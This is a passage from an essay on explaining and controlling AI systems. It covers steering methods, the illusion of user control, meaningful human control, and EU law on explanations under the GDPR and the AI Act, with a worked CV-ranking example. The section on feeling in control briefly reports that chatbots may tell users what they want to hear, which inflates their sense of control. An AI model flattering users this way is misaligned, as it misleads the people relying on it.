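If any rating is 0, the score is 0. Steering that is strong enough to earn 2 for the concept but reduces the other ratings to 1 scores 1.2, while an answer with ratings of 1, 2 and 2 scores 1.5. The measure therefore penalises a method that raises the concept rating but lowers the others.

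Prompting worked best, followed by fine-tuning. The prompts only told the model to include the concept, so the most effective method required no explanation of the model's internals. Features from sparse autoencoders did worse than the simpler method of subtracting one set of average activations from another, which Karny's group used to find a direction for empathy.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, defend the autoencoders. Wu and colleagues had used features labelled by language models and applied one steering strength to all of them. Jørgensen and Hansen instead matched features to the tags that people had given their posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites, and chose a strength for each feature. The features then did almost as well as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute, but prompting was still better.

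This suggests that accurate labels improve control, as the argument predicts. However, the labels are not the only possible cause of the improvement, because the new method also adjusted the strengths and excluded features that had little effect on the output. It kept only the 50 best matches at a time, so a developer who wanted some other concept might find no suitable feature. Jørgensen and Hansen add that the comparison with prompting can seem unfair, because developers train these models to follow instructions. That is a reason not to dismiss feature steering as a research method, but users still benefit from the training.

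The AxBench ratings only cover side effects that appear in the same answer. Wu and colleagues cite several studies in which steering with features, or with other directions in the activations, weakened the model's other abilities. In one study, by contrast, features gave the best available trade-off when researchers used them to stop a model from writing regular expressions, a kind of search pattern, in its code. Anthropic's 2024 case study on social bias, by Esin Durmus and colleagues, found that moderate steering did little damage to general abilities but could have unexpected effects. A feature the researchers associated with awareness of gender bias also affected bias about age. So a developer can't rely on a correct label for what activates a feature to predict everything that will change when she strengthens it. Prompts have side effects too, as Chang's tests of formality and reading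 difficulty showed.

### Feeling in control

People's feeling of control may be a poor guide to how much control they have. One participant who used EluciDebug's word controls said, "I felt in control of all the settings." Yet the group without those controls had produced better training data for a classifier that used a full word list.

The psychologist Ellen Langer described this problem in *The Illusion of Control* (1975). In one experiment, office workers bought lottery tickets for a dollar each. Those who had chosen their ticket later wanted $8.67 on average to sell it, while those who had been given one wanted $1.96. Choosing a ticket doesn't affect the odds, but Langer argued that people expect more success in games of chance that resemble tests of skill, for example by offering choices or practice.

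Prompting involves both skill and chance, so users can mistake a chance improvement for the effect of a change they made. If someone runs an unchanged prompt twice, the second picture will be better than the first about half the time. If she reruns it only when the first picture falls in the worse half of what the prompt typically produces, the second will be better about three times in four. A user who changes an irrelevant word whenever she is disappointed will therefore see the change appear to work just as often. She can find out whether it helped by running both versions several times.

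Even a little real control can make people much more willing to use an algorithm. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked people to forecast students' test results with either their own judgement or an imperfect algorithm. In one experiment, just under half chose the algorithm when they couldn't change its forecasts. About 70 per cent chose it when they could adjust each forecast slightly, and it made little difference whether the limit was 2, 5 or 10 percentiles. Those who could adjust the forecasts were also more satisfied with the process.

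This helped the participants because the algorithm forecast better than they did. With a worse algorithm, the same small concession could have made them rely on it when they shouldn't. A "Confirm" button or a slider might have the same effect on users of generative models, so their greater willingness to use a tool is not evidence that they can direct it.

Twenty-one of Volpato's 24 participants said they were aware of their control over conversations with chatbots. Many also thought users were mainly responsible for bad outcomes, and one argued that nobody had forced the user to trust the AI. But most of them were answering about an imaginary user, and might judge differently if a chatbot had harmed them.

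The study didn't measure how much control participants actually had. The transcripts suggest that they shared it with the chatbot. Chatbot messages averaged 266 words and users' messages 38, and in 42 of the 75 conversations the chatbot asked a personal question within its first three messages. Short messages can still be effective, as when one participant asked a chatbot to write less and it did. But half the participants worried that chatbots tell people what they want to hear. A chatbot that goes along with whatever a user types may strengthen her sense of being in charge.

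### Meaningful human control

If users accept responsibility because they feel in control, it matters whether they have the kind of control that makes a person responsible. Debates about autonomous weapons produced a standard for that kind of control, called meaningful human control. According to *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025), the campaign group Article 36 introduced the term in a 2013 report on British weapons, and it had become a central theme of United Nations discussions by 2014. The term still has no generally accepted definition.

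The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave the idea a theoretical basis in 2018. They drew on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's account of moral responsibility, under which a person is responsible for an action if it comes from a process that responds to reasons and that is her own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turned this into two conditions for technical systems:

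- **Tracking:** the system must respond to the relevant human reasons and to the relevant facts of the situation.
- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and must recognise that others can rightly hold her responsible for them.

Tracking doesn't require anyone to approve each output. A person who presses "Confirm" without reading the plan has the final say, but the system may still not be responding to her reasons. In the ibuprofen case, the relevant reasons include avoiding harm to the father and relieving his pain, and the relevant facts include his other medicines. A chatbot that warns about lisinopril but not about drugs that are safe with ibuprofen is tracking something that matters, unlike one that gives the same warning to everyone over seventy. Testers can learn a good deal about tracking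 by varying the question, without explaining the model's mechanism.

They must also decide whose reasons count. The company may have added the hidden instruction to reduce its risk of being sued. The chatbot would then respond to the company's reasons instead of the woman's. An explanation could reveal this conflict but not settle whose reasons should prevail.

### How much explanation tracing requires

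On a demanding view, a person can answer for a system only if she understands how it reaches its decisions. Liu and Xu define meaningful human control as including both this understanding and the ability to intervene effectively. If understanding means knowing the internal mechanism, nobody can currently meet the standard for a large language model. As Barez and colleagues put it, developers specify how a model learns but not what it learns.

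The tracing condition itself requires less. We hold drivers responsible although few could explain how their brakes work. They know what the brakes do, roughly how far a car travels before it stops, and that wet roads lengthen that distance. Someone responsible for a chatbot similarly needs to know what it does reliably, where it tends to fail and what harm the failures could cause. Repeated tests can provide much of this knowledge, and an explanation adds to it if it lets her predict failures that the tests missed.

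Brakes, however, behave much more regularly than a chatbot that people can ask about anything. If a model's failures follow no pattern that users can recognise, a list of past mistakes won't prepare them for the next one. It then becomes more useful to explain how the model works and to restrict the chatbot to questions that testers have covered. The right level of human control also depends on the stakes. Liu and Xu suggest letting AI handle routine work such as data entry alone, requiring human supervision for content moderation, and leaving the final decision to people in surgery or the use of weapons. A person who makes the final decision still needs enough time and information to disagree with the AI.

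With commercial chatbots, the necessary knowledge is often divided. The model's developer may know its general weaknesses, and another company may have written the hidden instruction. The user knows her father's medical history but has seen neither the instruction nor the test results. Each has a partial explanation, and perhaps none can foresee the bad advice that results from the combination. Telling the user that she is in charge doesn't give her the missing knowledge. Tracing would be much more secure if someone at the company offering the chatbot had read the full prompt, knew how the model had performed on questions about drugs, and had the authority to change the instruction or withdraw the service.

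## What the law accepts as a sufficient explanation

The law partly determines what people at a company need to understand about its AI and what they have to tell others. In the European Union, a court and a legislature have both decided how much explanation is enough, and neither required an account of every step in the computation.

### The right to meaningful information

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision made by software alone if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right doesn't apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Even when a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can give their view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

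Article 15(1)(h) also entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved". She can request it from the controller, the organisation that decides how to use her data. Lawyers disagreed about whether this was a right to an explanation, because the regulation mentions an explanation of the decision only in a recital, one of the introductory passages that set out its aims.

Few companies admit to leaving important decisions entirely to software, so the law's reach depends heavily on what counts as an automated decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interpreted the term broadly in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. The law firm Arthur Cox explains in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects about automated decisions* that a credit score is itself such a decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when making, carrying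 out or ending a contract.

### A refused phone contract

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22, began when a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet's software had assessed her as not creditworthy. When she asked for an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet told her it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". It also sent her a score indicating very good credit standing, which was inconsistent with the refusal.

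A court in Vienna asked an expert what information the firm still had to give her. The expert's list included the data about her that went into the score, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let her check this information, the firm would also have to provide a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

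The CJEU held that the customer had a genuine right to an explanation of both how the mechanism worked and the result in her case. The firm had to describe the procedure and principles it had actually applied, in a way that let her understand which of her data it had used. A complex formula would not be enough, nor would a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible. The firm had to explain the calculation even if it was complex.

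The court reasoned that an explanation should help people contest a decision, which they can't do effectively if they don't understand the reasons for it. A customer who receives a formula with 40 terms may still not know whether to correct her address or object to the use of her age. A partial explanation that tells her this is more useful, and under this judgment it can satisfy the law when the full formula doesn't.

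The judgment gives one example of what might suffice, a counterfactual explanation. The Vienna court could find it transparent and intelligible enough to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result. The CJEU refers to profiling like that in the case, and doesn't say that counterfactuals are always sufficient or always necessary.

The firm must describe what it "actually" did, which in effect requires a faithful explanation. A plausible account of how credit scoring usually works would not be enough. If the Vienna court confirmed that the real assessment differed from the score the customer had received, Dun & Bradstreet would have to explain the difference.

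She might still be unable to tell whether the new explanation was true. The Vienna court had pointed out that the right would be useless if companies could supply false information. But the CJEU did not adopt the expert's list. Under its ruling, a company that believes an explanation would reveal other people's data or a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see.

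Dun & Bradstreet therefore couldn't end the dispute just by claiming secrecy. Austria also couldn't keep a rule that generally denied people access whenever it would compromise a business secret, because EU law requires authorities to weigh the competing interests in each case. The customer might not receive everything she asked for, but that weighing shouldn't end in a refusal to tell her anything.

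### What the AI Act adds

The GDPR right arises from a decision about a person, whereas the EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems according to their risk. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses in areas such as employment, education and law enforcement. The law firm Lewis Silkin points out in *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) that not every system in these areas is high-risk. AI in products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I can also be high-risk. The Act calls the company that supplies a system its provider and the organisation that uses it the deployer.

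Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the system's purpose, its tested accuracy and the known circumstances that could create risks. They must also describe the system's ability to explain its output, but only "where applicable".

Article 14 requires the provider to supply the system in a form that enables the people overseeing it to understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces, though people can be aware of a bias without overcoming it. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) analyses the legal implications of the Act's attempt to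 "de-bias" human oversight.

Under Article 86 of the EU AI Act, a person can ask the deployer of an AI system for clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The article covers the systems in Annex III except those for critical infrastructure, and applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. Unlike the GDPR right, the Article 86 right doesn't require the decision to be fully automated.

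*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed Articles 13 and 14, partly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The table gives the new dates.

| Provision | Who owes what | What it covers | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | The controller explains the logic to the person | Fully automated decisions with significant effects | In force since 2018 |
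| AI Act, Article 13 | The provider enables the deployer to interpret the output | High-risk systems | 2 December 2027 for Annex III, 2 August 2028 for Annex I |
| AI Act, Article 14 | The provider makes effective human oversight possible | High-risk systems | The same dates as Article 13 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The deployer explains the system's role and the decision's main elements to the person | Annex III systems, except those for critical infrastructure | 2 August 2026 on paper |

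The Omnibus did not postpone Article 86. The law firm Steptoe notes in *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* that obligations the amendments don't address keep their original dates. But Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk don't take effect until December 2027, so it is unclear whether anyone can use the right to an explanation before then. If they can, deployers must already explain their decisions, although providers don't yet have to give deployers the information they need to do so.

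For high-risk systems already on the market when the high-risk rules take effect, a transitional rule applies the Act to providers and deployers only if the system's design later changes significantly. The rule also covers new copies of the same model. Read literally, it suspends Article 86 for these systems too, so a company that keeps using an unchanged system from early 2027 might never owe anyone an explanation under that article. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design does not change.

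### A language model that ranks job applicants

Suppose an employer receives 400 applications for a job and uses software built on a language model to score each CV from 0 to 100. A recruiter reads only the top 20. One applicant scores 61 and comes 143rd, while the person in 20th place scores 74.

The ranking alone has excluded her, along with 379 others. A GDPR recital gives recruitment without any human intervention as an example of an automated decision. The reasoning in the SCHUFA case supports this reading, although that case concerned credit scores. She can therefore probably demand an explanation under the GDPR. If the recruiter had read every CV and treated the score as one factor among several, she would probably have had to rely on Article 86 instead.

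The easiest explanation to produce is the model's own, for example that the applicant lacks experience of managing budgets. This is concise and intelligible, but self-explanations often leave out what determined the answer, so the employer can't assume that it describes the principles "actually applied". To test it, the employer adds budget experience to her CV, scores it 50 times to allow for random sampling, and gets an average of 64. Removing a two-year career break raises the average to 76, which would have put her in the top 20, so the recruiter would have read her CV. The self-explanation would have led her to argue about budgets when she had grounds to object to how the software treated her career break.

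The result of this test is the kind of explanation the CJEU suggested, but it covers only the changes someone thought to try, and a CV contains far more details than a typical credit record. It also misses any instruction that was in every prompt, such as one to prefer people who live nearby. The employer should therefore also tell her what criteria the prompt contained, which of her data the model received and where the cut-off fell. It can do this without understanding how the model works internally. Together with a few tested variations, this information would probably satisfy the GDPR standard, though it is far from a complete explanation. If the software's provider claims that the prompt is a trade secret, an authority or court must decide how much of it she may see.

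Other kinds of explanation would help her less. A heatmap over her CV might show which passages mattered, but some standard heatmap methods identify them no better than chance. An attribution graph, like the formula in the Austrian case, is too complex for her to understand, though experts might use one to check the employer's explanation on behalf of an authority.

Article 86 seems to require less. The employer would have to say that software ranked the applications and that the recruiter read only the top 20, and then give the main elements of the decision. Those elements would include whatever lowered her score, so the employer would need the same tests. If the recruiter had read her CV and rejected her, the recruiter's own reasons might be enough, even if the low score had influenced them. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision-making*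 (2026) that explanations under Article 86 must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. This reading would bring the article close to the CJEU's standard, but the article doesn't mention challenging a decision.

Under Article 13, the employer needs to know what a score of 61 means, and test results can show this better than an account of the mechanism. If the same CV scores anywhere from 55 to 67 on repeated runs, the order of the middle candidates is largely due to chance. The employer also needs to know whether the scores are less accurate for some groups of people. A provider whose system can't explain individual scores might argue that the duty to describe an explanation function isn't "applicable", but it would still have to meet the general requirement that deployers can interpret the output.

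The provider might respond to Article 14 by displaying a paragraph of reasons beside each score. This could help the recruiter interpret the ranking, but it could also strengthen automation bias, since participants in Kim's study accepted more wrong answers when those answers came with an explanation. Links from each score to the relevant lines of the CV would be easier to check.

The power to override the ranking doesn't help the 380 applicants whose CVs the recruiter never opens. Reading them all at three minutes each would take 19 hours, but reading a random 20 would take one hour. If one in ten of the 380 deserved an interview, the sample would include at least one of them nearly nine times in ten. Without some such check, the recruiter has the final say but not meaningful human control. The Act doesn't expressly require such a check for recruitment. It is stricter about remote biometric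 identification, where two competent people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

### What a chatbot user is owed

The woman who asked about ibuprofen can't use any of these rights to find out why the chatbot gave its advice. She decides what to do with the advice, so the company has made no decision about her. Annex III also does not list answering general questions from the public among its uses.

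Her protections under the AI Act are in Article 50, which has applied since 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's summary, providers must make sure people know when they are interacting with an AI system, and must add machine-readable marks that help others detect AI-generated content. Providers whose systems were on the market before 2 August have until 2 December 2026 to add the marks. Neither duty requires the company to explain an answer or disclose a hidden instruction. Under the GDPR she can ask for the personal data the company holds about her, which would probably include her side of the conversation, though she already knows that part.

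The tenant whose landlord used a chatbot to assess her application is in a stronger position. If he drew strongly on its assessment in rejecting her, she can probably ask which facts about her counted and how different facts would have changed the result. The landlord may know no more about the model than she does, but he can test this by changing one fact in his prompt and running it again several times.
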